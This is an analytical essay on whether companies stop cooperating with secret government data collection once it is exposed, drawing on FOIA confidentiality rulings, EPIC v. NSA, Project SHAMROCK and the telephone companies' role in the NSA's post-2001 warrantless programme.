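# Whether exposing secret government data collection makes firms stop cooperating

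## The claim that exposure drives firms away, and how to test it

Police forces and intelligence agencies have obtained call records from telephone companies, payment records from banks and passenger lists from airlines. Some of these arrangements are public, set out in statutes or contracts that anyone can read. Others are secret, and officials who defend the secrecy often say that a company will stop helping once its customers find out. US officials said so when they urged newspapers not to reveal the government's access to the records of SWIFT, the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, and again when they asked reporters not to name the internet companies in PRISM, a National Security Agency (NSA) collection programme.

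The cooperation argument predicts that firms will stop helping a government collect data if their secret cooperation is exposed. Enough secret arrangements have become public to test this by looking at what the firms did next. Nobody seems to have done this systematically. The answer matters for possible new programmes as well as old ones. A government that wanted to monitor AI developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) without telling the public could give the same reason for secrecy.

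### The argument step by step

Written out in full, the cooperation argument has five steps:

1. The government needs the firm's help to get the data.
2. The firm can refuse.
3. Disclosure makes helping more costly for the firm, which may lose customers, face lawsuits or fall out with foreign governments.
4. Because of those costs, the firm refuses or helps less.
5. What the government then loses outweighs the public's interest in knowing about the arrangement.

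How much the government needs a firm's help is a question of fact. In *Secrecy Surrogates*, a law-review article on who can check government secrecy, Deeks (2020) calls technology companies essential partners of the US executive branch because they know the targets of hostile cyber operations well and sometimes control those targets. An agency needs any one firm much less if it can buy the same records from a competitor or get them with a court order. Whether the firm can refuse is mainly a question of law, though refusing lawfully may still be expensive for a company that depends on government contracts.

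The costs of disclosure and the firm's response to them are both questions of fact, and they can come apart. A firm may suffer badly from a disclosure and carry on, because the government pays well, because its managers believe in the programme, or because a statute shields it from lawsuits. Another may leave over a story that hardly any customer noticed. It isn't even clear that firms always prefer silence. Deeks notes that technology companies have sometimes gone to court to contest the government's decision to keep a programme secret, which is an odd thing to do if publicity is what they fear most. (A firm might of course sue because rumours have already spread and the true facts are milder.)

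The last step is a value judgement that depends partly on facts. The loss can, at least in principle, be measured as the difference between what the firm supplied and what the government can get some other way, but how much weight the public's interest deserves is a matter of judgement. After the 2013 disclosures of NSA surveillance, the Federation of American Scientists argued strongly for that interest in *Secret Surveillance and the Crisis of Legitimacy*. It said that secrecy had inhibited public debate and made informed consent impossible, and recalled that the Director of National Intelligence had told a Senate hearing in March 2013 that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. Deeks considers some refusals a benefit in themselves, because she sees companies as a check on unlawful or ill-judged secret operations, though only as long as the executive needs their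 cooperation.

If most firms keep cooperating after exposure, the risk of losing them is a weak reason for secrecy, although counting the firms that leave doesn't measure how much public knowledge is worth. Officials have other reasons for secrecy, such as the risk of warning the people under surveillance, and those have to be judged separately.

### Who may refuse, and who knows

Whether the steps apply to an arrangement depends on whether the firm can refuse to cooperate and on who knows about the arrangement. Cooperation is voluntary if the firm may lawfully refuse, whether or not the government pays for it, and compelled if a subpoena, a court order or a statute requires it. An arrangement is secret from the public if the firm knows that it supplies data but its customers do not. It is secret from the firm if the government takes the data, or tracks the firm's goods, without the firm's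 knowledge. The four invented examples below cover the combinations.

| | Secret from the public | Secret from the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary cooperation | A parcel company sells the police a nightly copy of its delivery addresses. Its customers have no idea. | A hosting company invites an agency's engineers to repair a security fault. They leave behind a device that copies traffic. |
| Compelled cooperation | A court orders a telephone company to hand over call records and forbids it to tell anyone. | Customs law obliges a shipper to open its crates for inspection. The inspectors hide a tracker in one of them. |

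The claim that exposure drives firms away fits the parcel company best, because it can stop cooperating at any time and has customers to lose. The telephone company cannot lawfully stop, so exposure has to affect its cooperation indirectly. The company may fight the next order in court, comply slowly, or keep fewer records.

The hosting company and the shipper never agreed to the collection. They let officials in for some other purpose, one freely and the other because the law required it, and they were not supplying data that they could now withhold. The government instead risks losing the access it abused and the firm's goodwill in other dealings. The argument fails if an agency taps a cable without involving the company that owns it, because the agency needed no help.

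### How much proof American courts have asked for

Some of the most explicit versions of the cooperation argument appear in lawsuits under the US Freedom of Information Act. Anyone may request federal records under the Act, and agencies must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, and also commercial or financial information that the government obtained from someone and that is "privileged or confidential". Congress did not define "confidential", so judges had to, and in effect they were deciding how seriously to take the prediction that suppliers of information will stop providing it.

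In *National Parks and Conservation Association v. Morton* (1974), Judge Tamm defined "confidential" for the federal appeals court in Washington. The association wanted to see audits and financial statements of the companies that run concessions in national parks. Tamm ruled that such information is confidential if releasing it is likely either to impair the government's ability to obtain necessary information in the future or to cause substantial harm to the competitive position of whoever supplied it.

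The impairment test is the cooperation argument in legal form. Without an assurance of confidentiality, Tamm wrote, people with useful information "may decline to cooperate with officials". He supported this with congressional debates and reports and an earlier ruling of his own court. Senator Humphrey, for instance, had warned in 1964 that the Bureau of Labor Statistics might lose its sources. Tamm named no supplier that had stopped cooperating. He did not need one in this case, because the park companies had to file the papers as a condition of operating in the parks, so publication would presumably not cut off the supply. He sent the case back to the trial court to consider only competitive harm.

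A long legal dispute over nuclear safety reports concerned what an agency must do to prove impairment. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the operators of US nuclear plants formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It gathered candid accounts of safety incidents from plant employees and passed its reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on the understanding that the regulator would not release them. In 1984 a group called the Critical Mass Energy Project asked for the reports. The trial judge sided with the NRC, but an appeals panel reversed him in 1987 because it saw too little evidence that the regulator would lose anything.

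The 1987 panel said the NRC could make its case by showing either that it would be left without the information if INPO stopped volunteering the reports, or that other ways of getting the reports carried a significant risk of making them less valuable. The panel ruled out the first because the NRC had ample power to order its licensees to produce the reports. That left the question of quality, and in 1991 another panel asked, much as a social scientist would, for testimony from working-level employees on how much confidentiality affected their willingness to talk to INPO's analysts.

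The testimony never decided the case. The full court took it over, and in 1992 seven of its eleven judges dropped the requirement. Judge Buckley (1992), writing for the seven in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, kept Tamm's test for information that firms must supply. Information that they volunteer would count as confidential if the supplier would not customarily release it to the public. He called it "a matter of common sense" that disclosure would jeopardise the government's future supply of information, and thought that people whose confidences the government had betrayed would in all likelihood refuse further help. Under his rule, an agency still had to prove that the supplier customarily kept such information private. But many firms do this routinely, so it is weak evidence of how they would respond to a leak.

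Ruth Bader Ginsburg, later a Supreme Court justice, dissented for the other four judges. She objected that courts would no longer check whether disclosure would harm anyone, and noted that the NRC had conceded its power to compel the reports. She also cited a 1990 ruling on test results for silicone breast implants. The trial judge in that case accepted that publication might damage voluntary cooperation but still rejected the government's impairment claim, because compulsion would produce exactly the same results.

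The group that wanted the reports alleged that the NRC had planned much wider compulsory reporting until the industry offered a voluntary scheme instead. It feared that agencies and firms would use such deals to keep information from the public. Buckley answered that the Act does not require an agency to use its powers in whatever way makes the most information public.

The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in March 1993, as the Justice Department told federal agencies at the time. The department's guidance, *The Critical Mass Distinction Under Exemption 4* (1993), described two standards that would apply from then on, one for required submissions and one for voluntary ones.

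In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled on the meaning of "confidential" in a dispute over data on the food-stamp payments that individual grocery shops redeemed. According to the Justice Department's case summary, *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Court held that commercial or financial information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and provides it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A court applying this test need not ask whether release would harm anyone or whether suppliers would leave. Fenster's *Court gives broad meaning to “confidential” in FOIA exemption* reports that the dissenting justices objected to the loss of the harm requirement because they thought it conflicted with the Act's general purpose of broad disclosure. In 1974 an agency that relied on impairment had to show that suppliers were likely to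 hold back information, but by 2019 an agency with a promise of privacy on file could win without addressing whether they would.

Intelligence agencies found it easier to withhold records under a different exemption. In January 2010 Google announced that attackers had broken into its systems, mainly to get into the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists, and its chief legal officer wrote that the company was working with the relevant US authorities. On 4 February two newspapers reported that Google had contacted the NSA. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, asked the NSA the same day for any agreement with Google on cyber security and any communications about Gmail. The agency replied that it could neither confirm nor deny that such records existed, which lawyers call a Glomar response. EPIC sued in September 2010 and lost the following July, according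 to its *FOIA Cases*.

EPIC lost again on appeal. In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Agency*, Judge Brown (2012) relied on a single piece of government evidence, a written declaration by NSA official Diane Janosek. Under the court's precedents, such a declaration is enough if it is reasonably specific and looks "logical" or "plausible", and if no evidence contradicts it or points to bad faith. The NSA did not have to show that disclosure would do any particular harm because, on the court's reading, Congress had already decided that disclosure is potentially harmful when it passed a 1959 statute protecting information about the agency's activities. Brown accepted Janosek's explanation that an answer about Google might reveal whether the NSA had investigated the attack and judged it a threat to government computers, many of which run on commercial products. She also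 held that the press reports did not affect the result, because the NSA itself had never acknowledged a relationship.

Brown gave the cooperation argument as a further reason for accepting the agency's reply, though her ruling would have been the same without it. If companies knew that a request under the Act could expose their approaches to the NSA, she wrote, they "might hesitate or decline to contact the agency". She cited nothing to support this, not even the declaration, and named no company that had hesitated.

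Google's conduct is mild evidence against the claim, since the company had voluntarily told the public that it was working with the authorities, although it did not name the NSA. The case also differs from the arrangements that matter most here. A company that reports a break-in wants something from the government and has little to be ashamed of. Handing over customers' messages is much more awkward, so a company that does it might well react more strongly to publicity.

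The nuclear regulator and the NSA both won their cases. The safety reports stayed private and the NSA acknowledged nothing, so nobody learned whether INPO or Google would have behaved differently after an official release. When a court accepts the prediction and keeps the information secret, it also prevents anyone from testing the prediction. The evidence therefore has to come from arrangements that became public anyway, through a leak, the press, an inquiry, a court case or an official release.

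### What to look for after a disclosure

A firm can react in several ways that an outsider has some hope of observing:

- Withdrawal: the firm ends or suspends the supply of data.
- A move to legal orders: the firm goes on supplying data but now insists on a binding order.
- Litigation: the firm challenges the government's demands, or asks a court for permission to tell the public more. Customers may sue the firm as well.
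- Technical changes that leave less data to hand over: the firm deletes records sooner, stops collecting some of them, or encrypts messages so that only the customers can read them.
- No change.

Exposure can lead to withdrawal, a move to legal orders, technical changes or litigation. These outcomes can occur together, and they support the cooperation argument to very different degrees. Withdrawal is what the argument predicts. After a move to legal orders, the government still gets data, but it spends time on paperwork and loses any data that no judge would let it collect, which many people would consider a gain. Technical changes may hurt the government more than withdrawal does, because a court order cannot produce records that no longer exist. Litigation may lead to any of the other outcomes or end without a result.

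The hardest outcome to establish is that exposure did not change a firm's cooperation. A firm that announces its withdrawal and quietly resumes a year later looks, from outside, just like one that really stopped. Observers may also wrongly conclude that nothing has changed when a firm says nothing in public but privately tells the agency that it now requires an order.

Even a complete record of what each firm did before and after would not show what the disclosure caused. Suppose that ten firms supply an agency before a leak and seven supply it a year later. The difference is three. But if two of those three firms had already decided to leave, say because their contracts were running out, the leak cost the agency one firm. Or suppose that ten firms supplied data before the leak and ten after it, when four more would have joined had nothing come out. The comparison shows no effect, and the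 leak cost the agency four. In general:

observed change = (level after disclosure − level there would have been without it) + (level there would have been without it − level before)

The first bracket is the effect of disclosure, and the second is the change that would have happened anyway. In the example of the three departures, the sum is −3 = −1 − 2; in the example of the missing recruits, it is 0 = −4 + 4. A before-and-after comparison gives only the total on the left. To find the effect of disclosure, researchers must estimate how many firms would have been helping if the collection had stayed secret, a number nobody can observe.

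In January 2010, after the attack, Google began to encrypt all Gmail traffic to and from its servers automatically, which made messages harder for anyone, including governments, to read in transit. A few weeks later, newspapers reported the company's contact with the NSA. The encryption could not have been a response to that disclosure, but someone who knew only that both happened that winter could easily mistake it for one.

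Some evidence can partly show whether exposure made a firm stop cooperating. Firms' internal papers and sworn statements sometimes give reasons. A decline in cooperation that began well before the leak suggests another cause. Researchers can also compare the exposed firm with similar firms that nobody named, but the managers of those firms read about the leak too. If they also pull back, the comparison understates the effect.

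Judges have made this prediction about two different groups. Buckley made it about suppliers whose confidence the government had broken, and Brown about any company that might think of calling the NSA. What an exposed supplier did afterwards often becomes public eventually. But a company that considers approaching an agency and decides against it usually leaves no record, so there will be little evidence for Brown's version even if she was right.

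The known cases may also be unrepresentative, a problem called selection bias. Programmes of doubtful legality may be more likely to leak, since they trouble the people who work on them, and firms may be quicker to abandon a programme once its legality is in question. Known cases would then exaggerate how often firms withdraw. But they could instead understate it, because the companies most afraid of exposure may have refused to help in the first place and so had no cooperation to withdraw.

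## The telegraph companies and Project SHAMROCK, 1945–1975

From August 1945 to May 1975, American telegraph companies secretly gave the US government copies of millions of international telegrams under an arrangement codenamed SHAMROCK. No law required this, and nobody paid them. In 1975 a Senate committee chaired by Frank Church investigated the programme and published the companies' names over the administration's objections.

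Project SHAMROCK is a weak test of whether exposure makes firms stop cooperating. The companies helped voluntarily and their role was officially exposed, but the collection had stopped some months before the public heard of it, so they had nothing left to withdraw. The case is more useful for understanding how firms weighed the risk of exposure when they joined, and on what terms companies helped the government afterwards.

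### How the companies came to join

During the Second World War, censorship law gave military censors access to all international telegrams, and the censors passed the relevant foreign ones to military intelligence. The Army wanted to keep receiving them in peacetime, so on 18 August 1945 it sent two men to New York to ask the telegraph companies for foreign governments' messages. *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans* (1976), the Church Committee's chapter on the NSA, describes the visit using Army papers that the NSA produced only in March 1976, months after the committee thought it had finished.

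An official at ITT "very definitely and finally refused" to cooperate with the Army. Army representatives then persuaded a vice-president of Western Union to help, returned to ITT on 21 August and suggested that it would not want to be the only company to refuse. ITT's president agreed to help, and RCA's president was also willing. Western Union would help unless the Attorney General ruled the interception illegal, ITT would help if he decided that it was not illegal, and RCA wanted to hear from him before it gave final approval.

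The companies' lawyers all advised against taking part. Section 605 of the Communications Act of 1934 forbade anyone who transmitted a telegram to divulge its contents or even its existence. Army representatives reported that the executives feared a civil court would find the interception illegal, whatever the Army's and Navy's lawyers thought. They also feared that the communications union, which had often reported the companies for minor breaches of the rules, might reveal this major one, with "severe repercussions".

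The companies therefore expected exposure to hurt them, as the cooperation argument supposes, but they still joined SHAMROCK. ITT and Western Union were taking part by 1 September 1945, and RCA by 9 October. The committee found no proof that Attorney General Tom Clark had given them the assurance they wanted.

The companies remained uneasy. In March 1946 an Army officer wrote that Western Union and RCA had put themselves in "precarious positions", because nobody had established that the operation was legal. Only two or three people in each company knew about it. In 1947 the companies demanded assurances from the Secretary of Defense, the Attorney General and the President that their help was essential to the national interest and that they would not face prosecution. Defense Secretary James Forrestal met ITT and RCA on 16 December and gave these assurances in President Truman's name. According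 to the account that Church later read in public, he also promised them no public exposure while the administration was in office. He warned that he could not bind his successors.

The companies asked again in 1949, and Forrestal's successor, Louis Johnson, told them that the President and the Attorney General approved. The committee found no evidence that they ever asked after that.

Forrestal's office had meanwhile tried to replace promises with a law. In June 1948 it asked Congress to amend section 605 so that agencies chosen by the President could obtain the messages of foreign governments. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the amendment in a closed session, though not unanimously, and let its chairman decide whether to send it to the full Senate. A Defense Department representative told him that the department did not want "an airing of the whole matter" there, and the bill apparently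 went no further.

Secrecy thus helped keep the companies from getting the protection they had been asking for. Officials can make a promise privately, but it lasts only while they are in office. More lasting protection requires a statute, which Congress has to debate. The cooperation argument accounts for the harm publicity does to a firm but not for this harm from secrecy.

### What each company supplied

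RCA Global, the RCA subsidiary that carried international telegrams, rejected two of the Army's proposals. The official in charge thought tapping the company's overseas lines was not feasible and did not want RCA employees to sort messages for the Army. He agreed instead to provide paper tapes of all international messages, which Army staff sorted by hand in an office on RCA's premises in New York. ITT World Communications also handed over almost all its messages.

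Western Union kept more control. It had its own employees pick out the foreign messages and photograph them on microfilm, which in New York a courier collected at about four each morning. From 1959 it also let the government copy all its traffic to one foreign country. (Its international business became a separate company, Western Union International, in 1963.)

| | RCA Global | ITT World Communications | Western Union International |
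|---|---|---|---|
| Telegrams supplied | Nearly all international traffic | Nearly all international traffic | Messages of certain foreign targets, plus everything sent to one country |
| Who sorted them | The government | The government | Mostly company staff |
| Magnetic tapes | From about 1963 | From about 1965 | Never |
| End of supply | May 1975 | May 1975 | 1972 |

The NSA inherited the programme when Truman created the agency in 1952. From 1964, magnetic tape allowed it to search RCA's telegrams by computer and pick out those of Americans on its "watch list", which came to include people active in the antiwar and civil rights movements. In the last two or three years of the programme, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month.

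The NSA never told the companies that it was selecting Americans' messages, and the committee found no sign that they ever asked. In Washington, staff at RCA Global and ITT World Communications mistakenly thought they were helping the FBI.

None of the three companies could find a written agreement. The few managers who knew of the arrangement assumed that it had been valid when it began, and none could recall a review by senior executives. The companies and the NSA denied that the firms had received money or favours, and the companies said they had acted purely out of patriotism. That may well be true of most of the thirty years, but ITT faced pressure in 1945.

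The committee thought taking Americans' telegrams without a warrant appeared to violate the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches. It was less sure about section 605, because a 1968 amendment had made the law on foreign intelligence unclear. But using the telegrams for other purposes, such as the watch list, seemed to violate that section.

### The company that stopped before anyone found out

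Western Union International left the project before Congress took an interest. Thomas Greenish, an executive vice-president, told congressional staff that in early 1965 he learned that the operations room held a microfilm machine the company did not own. He asked the NSA's courier for a letter authorising it. He recalled that no letter came and that the NSA took the machine away. But according to the NSA's papers, another vice-president discovered the machine in February 1968, and the courier could not explain the basis for the arrangement. The papers don't record whether anyone removed the machine.

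The copying of traffic to the one foreign country continued until 1972, when company officials discovered that too and stopped it. They had some trouble working out whom to tell, because the people who made the request in 1959 had said they were from Army intelligence.

The company did withdraw, three years before the public learned of the arrangement. Managers who had not made the arrangement discovered it and found no written justification. A newspaper story would presumably also have drawn their attention to it, so the episode gives the cooperation argument some support. But Greenish first asked for written authority, and he might have let the machine stay if the NSA had been able to produce it.

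The NSA knew it depended on the companies' goodwill. In 1970 officials discussed whether the FBI should take over SHAMROCK to learn more about domestic unrest, but the FBI did not want the job. Louis Tordella, the NSA's deputy director from 1958 to 1974, told the committee that the NSA had not wanted to jeopardise its working relationship with the companies.

### The order of events in 1975

L. Britt Snider, a 30-year-old lawyer on the Church Committee's staff, handled the Senate's inquiry into SHAMROCK. In *Unlucky SHAMROCK*, he recalls weeks of fruitless questions about the NSA. In May 1975, the committee received a roughly 800-page compilation in which CIA employees had recorded possible abuses by their agency. One passage mentioned a New York office that the CIA had provided for the NSA to copy telegrams.

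The programme ended in the same month. On 12 May the NSA's director, General Lew Allen, noted by hand that Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger had decided to end it, and collection stopped on 15 May. The committee did not ask the NSA about the New York office until early June, but its staff had already been visiting the agency, and senior CIA officials had discussed the office with a separate presidential commission in March. The government could see that the secret might soon come out.

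Accounts differ on why SHAMROCK ended. The NSA told the committee that the telegrams were no longer a valuable source of foreign intelligence and that the risk of exposure had increased. An NSA official who briefed Snider that summer played down the second reason. Asked whether Schlesinger had acted because the committee was on to the programme, he replied, "Not really". Church told a public hearing in November that the agency had ended the programme because it had come to doubt the programme's legality.

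No company asked to leave in any of these versions. The government ended SHAMROCK, so it would be a mistake to count RCA Global and ITT World Communications as firms that withdrew. If fear of exposure contributed, it did so in a way the cooperation argument does not describe, because officials gave up the programme before the companies had to choose whether to keep cooperating.

On 22 July the *New York Daily News* reported that the FBI and the NSA had routinely monitored commercial cable traffic for at least five years. In early August *The New York Times* published a similar report on the NSA. The leak made the agency more eager to give its side, and it finally briefed Snider.

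A House subcommittee under Bella Abzug planned a public hearing for 23 October. The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's file *Interception of Non-Verbal Communications by FBI and NSA* includes the statement she prepared for that day. All the cable companies had agreed to send witnesses, but a day or so before the hearing, RCA Global and ITT World Communications told her they would not appear without subpoenas.

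Abzug did not know why they had changed their minds, but she suspected the administration. *Hearing on the Interception of Non-Verbal Communications By the FBI and NSA* (House Subcommittee on Government Information and Individual Rights, 1976) lists the officials who visited her the day before the hearing: the Deputy Attorney General, a counsellor to the President, General Allen and an Assistant Secretary of Defense. Attorney General Edward Levi came on the morning of the hearing. All of them asked her to call it off on grounds of national security, but none would say what the danger was.

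Whatever the reason, the two companies insisted on a subpoena before they would speak to Congress, though they had handed over their customers' telegrams for thirty years without an order. This was probably cautious. The administration was pressing them to stay silent while Congress pressed them to testify, and a subpoena would at least have shown that they had no choice but to testify.

In her statement, Abzug reported what her staff had learned in interviews. RCA Global's operations manager in Washington told them that government agents came to his office at about three each morning, read the international cables and photographed those that interested them. He thought this had gone on until about May 1975. At ITT's Washington office, an FBI agent had collected the telegrams to and from selected countries every morning and returned them in the afternoon.

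The Senate committee was moving towards publication at the same time. On 28 October Church got a bare quorum to agree to release the report on SHAMROCK. Republican members who had been absent protested, and President Ford telephoned senators to ask them to reconsider. The next day Church described the programme in public without naming the companies. Levi then urged the committee, on Ford's behalf, not to publish the report, and in particular not to name the three firms. The committee voted to publish, largely along party lines as Snider remembers it, and on 6 November Church read the report into the public record, including the companies' names. Abzug's statement a fortnight earlier had already described the conduct of two of the three.

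### Whether officials feared losing the companies

The argument that exposure would deter cooperation came up mostly in private. In September 1975 Snider visited Tordella at home and suggested that the companies bore some responsibility for what the NSA had done with the tapes. Tordella lost his temper and said the companies had only done what the government asked. He warned that exposure would embarrass them and might bring lawsuits. By Snider's account, he added that it would "discourage other companies from cooperating with US intelligence for years to come".

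Snider was persuaded and recommended that the committee leave out the companies' names. He gave the same reasons to its chief counsel, Frederick Schwarz, who replied that the companies had a duty to protect their customers' privacy and deserved to be exposed. Snider says that Attorney General Levi's appeal to the senators generally followed the same arguments, so Levi probably gave them the prediction himself. The senators were not convinced, and some asked why embarrassment or lawsuits for the companies should make a report classified, especially as the programme was over.

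Officials gave different reasons in writing. In his letter to Abzug on 23 October, Allen cited a law meant to keep communications intelligence from "actual or potential enemies of the United States". In February 1976 Ford told officials not to comply with the House subcommittee's subpoenas. The Secretary of Defense said that disclosure would reveal sensitive intelligence procedures and could endanger "individuals assisting in our foreign intelligence efforts" and harm diplomacy. Neither letter mentions that companies might stop helping.

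Officials may have avoided the argument because making it would have confirmed that companies were helping, or because they considered it weak. The most explicit version comes from a memoir written more than twenty years later by a lawyer who had used the argument himself.

### What came after SHAMROCK

The companies did face the consequences that Tordella had predicted. The House subcommittee subpoenaed all three in February 1976. RCA Global and ITT World Communications replied that they had essentially no relevant documents. Western Union International sent Abzug's staff a letter in which Levi told the company to produce nothing, so at least this company was still willing to side with the government three months after Church had named it.

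The heads of RCA Global and ITT World Communications are on the witness lists for the House subcommittee's *Hearing on the Interception of Non-Verbal Communications* (1976) on 3 March and its *Hearing on the Interception of Non-Verbal Communications by the FBI and NSA* (1976) on 11 March. Snider watched Abzug berate executives of the three firms at one session and thought they were "getting a bum rap". Soon afterwards, a group who believed SHAMROCK had violated their rights sued the companies.

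Snider wondered whether the committee had ruined future cooperation, as Tordella had feared. He stayed in government, eventually becoming the CIA's inspector general, and concluded that it had not. Relations between the intelligence agencies and private companies endured, but lawyers became more involved, legal questions no longer went unanswered, and the responsible officials signed written agreements.

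His testimony is useful because he had predicted the opposite. But he names no company, gives no numbers, and might not have heard about firms that quietly refused. He describes something close to a move to legal orders, in which companies kept helping but wanted the authority in writing.

The agencies may have coped partly because they needed the telegraph companies less. Abzug's staff pointed out in February 1976 that telex, which let customers type messages directly to each other's machines, already carried far more international traffic than telegrams did. The House subcommittee suspected, on only circumstantial evidence, that SHAMROCK continued under another name, with technology that probably did not require access to the cable companies' premises. If it was right, the government could have lost all three companies' cooperation in 1975 without losing much intelligence.

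The telephone companies were in a different position, because a wiretap often did need their equipment. Their representatives were the only company witnesses to testify on 23 October. They said it was their policy to allow a national security tap when the head of the FBI sent a letter saying that it was necessary, and that they never checked whether national security was really involved. They explained this in open session, apparently without fearing that customers would leave. (In most places their customers had no other telephone company to go to.)

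In 1978, Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which created a secret court to authorise intelligence surveillance in the United States. A judge who approved surveillance could order a communications carrier to provide the necessary help and keep it secret, and the government had to pay the carrier at the prevailing rate. The Act also amended the wiretap law to bar lawsuits against carriers for help they gave under a court order or a written official certification that the law required no order.

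This protection was much of what the companies had wanted from Forrestal, but it would also survive a change of administration. Congress passed it only after a public scandal. A carrier that helped without an order or a certification could still be sued. That gap became a problem after 2001, and in 2008 Congress passed a law to shield companies for help they had already given.

FISA also makes later cooperation harder to interpret, because a carrier that receives a court order has to comply whether or not exposure has made it less willing to help. Snider's recollection is very general, but it matters because it also covers voluntary help.

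Britain's collection of telegrams was exposed eight years before America's, and it had relied on legal compulsion from the start. In February 1967 the *Daily Express* reported that the security authorities were regularly examining private telegrams sent abroad through the Post Office and commercial cable companies. The Official Secrets Act of 1920 allowed a minister to issue a warrant requiring the companies to hand over such messages. Prime Minister Harold Wilson accused the newspaper of ignoring D-notices, official requests to editors not to publish on certain subjects. The dispute that followed was about the press and hardly touched on whether the companies would keep cooperating.

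The British companies could not lawfully stop, and the 1920 power remained in force after the story. It is less clear whether officials kept collecting on the same scale. Even if they did, the companies' compliance would show that a legal duty can remain effective after publicity. It would not show what the companies would have done if they had been free to refuse, as RCA and ITT were.

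## Telephone companies and the warrantless programme, 2001–2008

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NSA asked American telephone companies for calls, emails and records without a court order. It told them that taking part was voluntary, whereas the British cable companies had not been free to refuse. Newspapers revealed the programme in December 2005 while it was still running, so these companies, unlike RCA and ITT, could still stop cooperating. The three main suppliers all continued. At least one wanted a court order, but it kept supplying records until it had one.

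The fullest account is the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *ST-09-0002 Working Draft* (2009), a classified review that *The Guardian* published in June 2013. Its main drawback is that the companies have letters instead of names, so a reader can follow Company A for more than five years without being sure which company it was.

### Letters from the NSA

On 4 October 2001 President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to collect the content of calls and internet messages where there was probable cause to believe that one party was in Afghanistan or involved in terrorism. He also authorised it to collect metadata, the records of who contacted whom and when. Much of this material travelled over cables inside the United States, where FISA would normally have required an order from its secret court. The authorisation lasted 30 days, and Bush kept renewing it until early 2007.

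Companies A and B had offered help before the NSA asked. B had noticed odd patterns in its domestic calling records around the time of the attacks and offered the records to the NSA. The agency had no authority to accept them and suggested the FBI instead. On 8 October the NSA told its staff to approach A, B and C, and all three soon agreed. The same review records the first calls as arriving on 6 and 7 October, which does not quite fit that date. The NSA estimated that the three companies gave it access to about 81% of international calls into and out of the country.

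The NSA sent the companies a list of telephone numbers, and the companies set their equipment to pick out the matching calls. For emails, it sent instructions directly to equipment on company premises. Companies A and B also handed over records of all calls on their long-distance and international networks, in hourly or daily batches. Analysts started with a suspect's number, found the numbers in contact with it, and then usually found the contacts of those numbers.

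The companies' written authority consisted of letters from the NSA, 147 by December 2006. In the first letters, the NSA stated that the President had authorised the request under his constitutional powers and that the Attorney General agreed. This was better than the assurances Forrestal had given the telegraph companies in 1947, which bound nobody after he left office. But the letters were not court orders, and the early ones apparently lacked the form of certification that protected carriers from lawsuits under the 1978 law.

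Congress might have given the companies a firmer legal basis for cooperating. Shortly after the attacks, the House intelligence committee asked the NSA to help draft a change to FISA that would let the President order surveillance without court approval, but the proposal was not enacted. The NSA Office of the Inspector General could not establish why, but was told that officials feared a public debate would compromise intelligence sources and methods. A bill to protect the telegraph companies had stalled in 1948 for much the same reason.

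The telegraph companies had denied taking any money. The NSA spent about $146 million on the warrantless programme in the five fiscal years to 2006, including an unspecified sum for partnerships with companies.

### Refusals while the programme was secret

Several companies refused, or nearly did, years before the public heard of the programme. In early 2002 the NSA asked Company E for call records to help protect the Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City. The chief executive agreed and the company wrote a proposal, but its general counsel decided against helping. Company F, an internet provider, asked for a letter from the Attorney General certifying that the programme was legal. Its chief executive agreed to take part, but the NSA's general counsel said the company never did, because it was worried about liability.

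In June 2003, when Company C was already supplying calls, its general counsel asked for a written opinion from the Attorney General and a directive to comply. He too cited liability. In August the Attorney General told the company by letter that the request was lawful and directed it to comply.

The NSA lost Company G as a possible supplier because of secrecy, not because the company refused. In April 2003 the company's general counsel wanted to consult an outside lawyer, and the NSA dropped the approach because it thought the risk of telling more people outweighed what the company could provide.

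The most famous refusal was by Qwest, a Denver telephone company. *USA Today*, relying on unnamed sources, reported in May 2006 that Qwest had declined to provide call records because it was uneasy about doing so without a warrant. Company E's story is similar, but the NSA Office of the Inspector General did not identify it as Qwest.

These refusals came before the programme was public, so publicity cannot have caused them. The reasons on record are mostly legal. But legal risk is hard to separate from the risk of exposure, since customers cannot sue over a programme they have never heard of. A general counsel who worries about lawsuits over a secret programme presumably also worries that it will become public.

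### After the newspaper stories

*The New York Times* held its story on the programme for about a year after the administration objected, then published it in December 2005. Bush acknowledged part of the programme on 17 December. In May 2006, *USA Today* went further and named companies, reporting that AT&T, BellSouth and Verizon had given the NSA the call records of tens of millions of Americans.

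Verizon denied that the NSA had approached it after the attacks or that it had agreed to supply data on its customers' domestic calls. A press report in the court files of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, pointed out that the NSA might still have gone to the long-distance companies whose networks also carried calls by Verizon's customers.

Within six weeks of the *Times* story, companies A, B and C received a letter with stronger legal assurance than before. On 24 January 2006 the Attorney General certified, in the terms of the 1978 law, that no court order was necessary and that their assistance "has been and is required". It is not clear whether the companies had asked for this.

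Vito Potenza, the NSA's general counsel, told the NSA Office of the Inspector General that after the *Times* story a provider became concerned about supplying call records without being compelled to. The provider must have been A or B, because only those two were still supplying such records. Justice Department lawyers had concluded in 2004 that this part of the programme was legally defensible, so the government had no pressing reason of its own to change it. According to Potenza, the provider's concern led to the change.

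On 24 May 2006 the FISA court issued an order for the call records. The NSA got essentially the same data as before, though fewer people could see it and the agency had to report more to the Justice Department. Collection continued without a break, and the DOJ Office of the Inspector General lists a renewal of the order as late as July 2013.

This is probably about the clearest example on the public record of a move to legal orders. A company that had supplied records voluntarily for years read about the programme in a newspaper and asked to be legally compelled to supply them. The government had to do some legal work and accept closer supervision.

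Calls and emails took longer to come under court orders. A, B and C kept supplying them on the President's authority for another thirteen months, until January 2007. These months are the best test in this case of voluntary cooperation after exposure. The test is imperfect because a company may not feel very free to refuse when it holds a letter describing its help as required.

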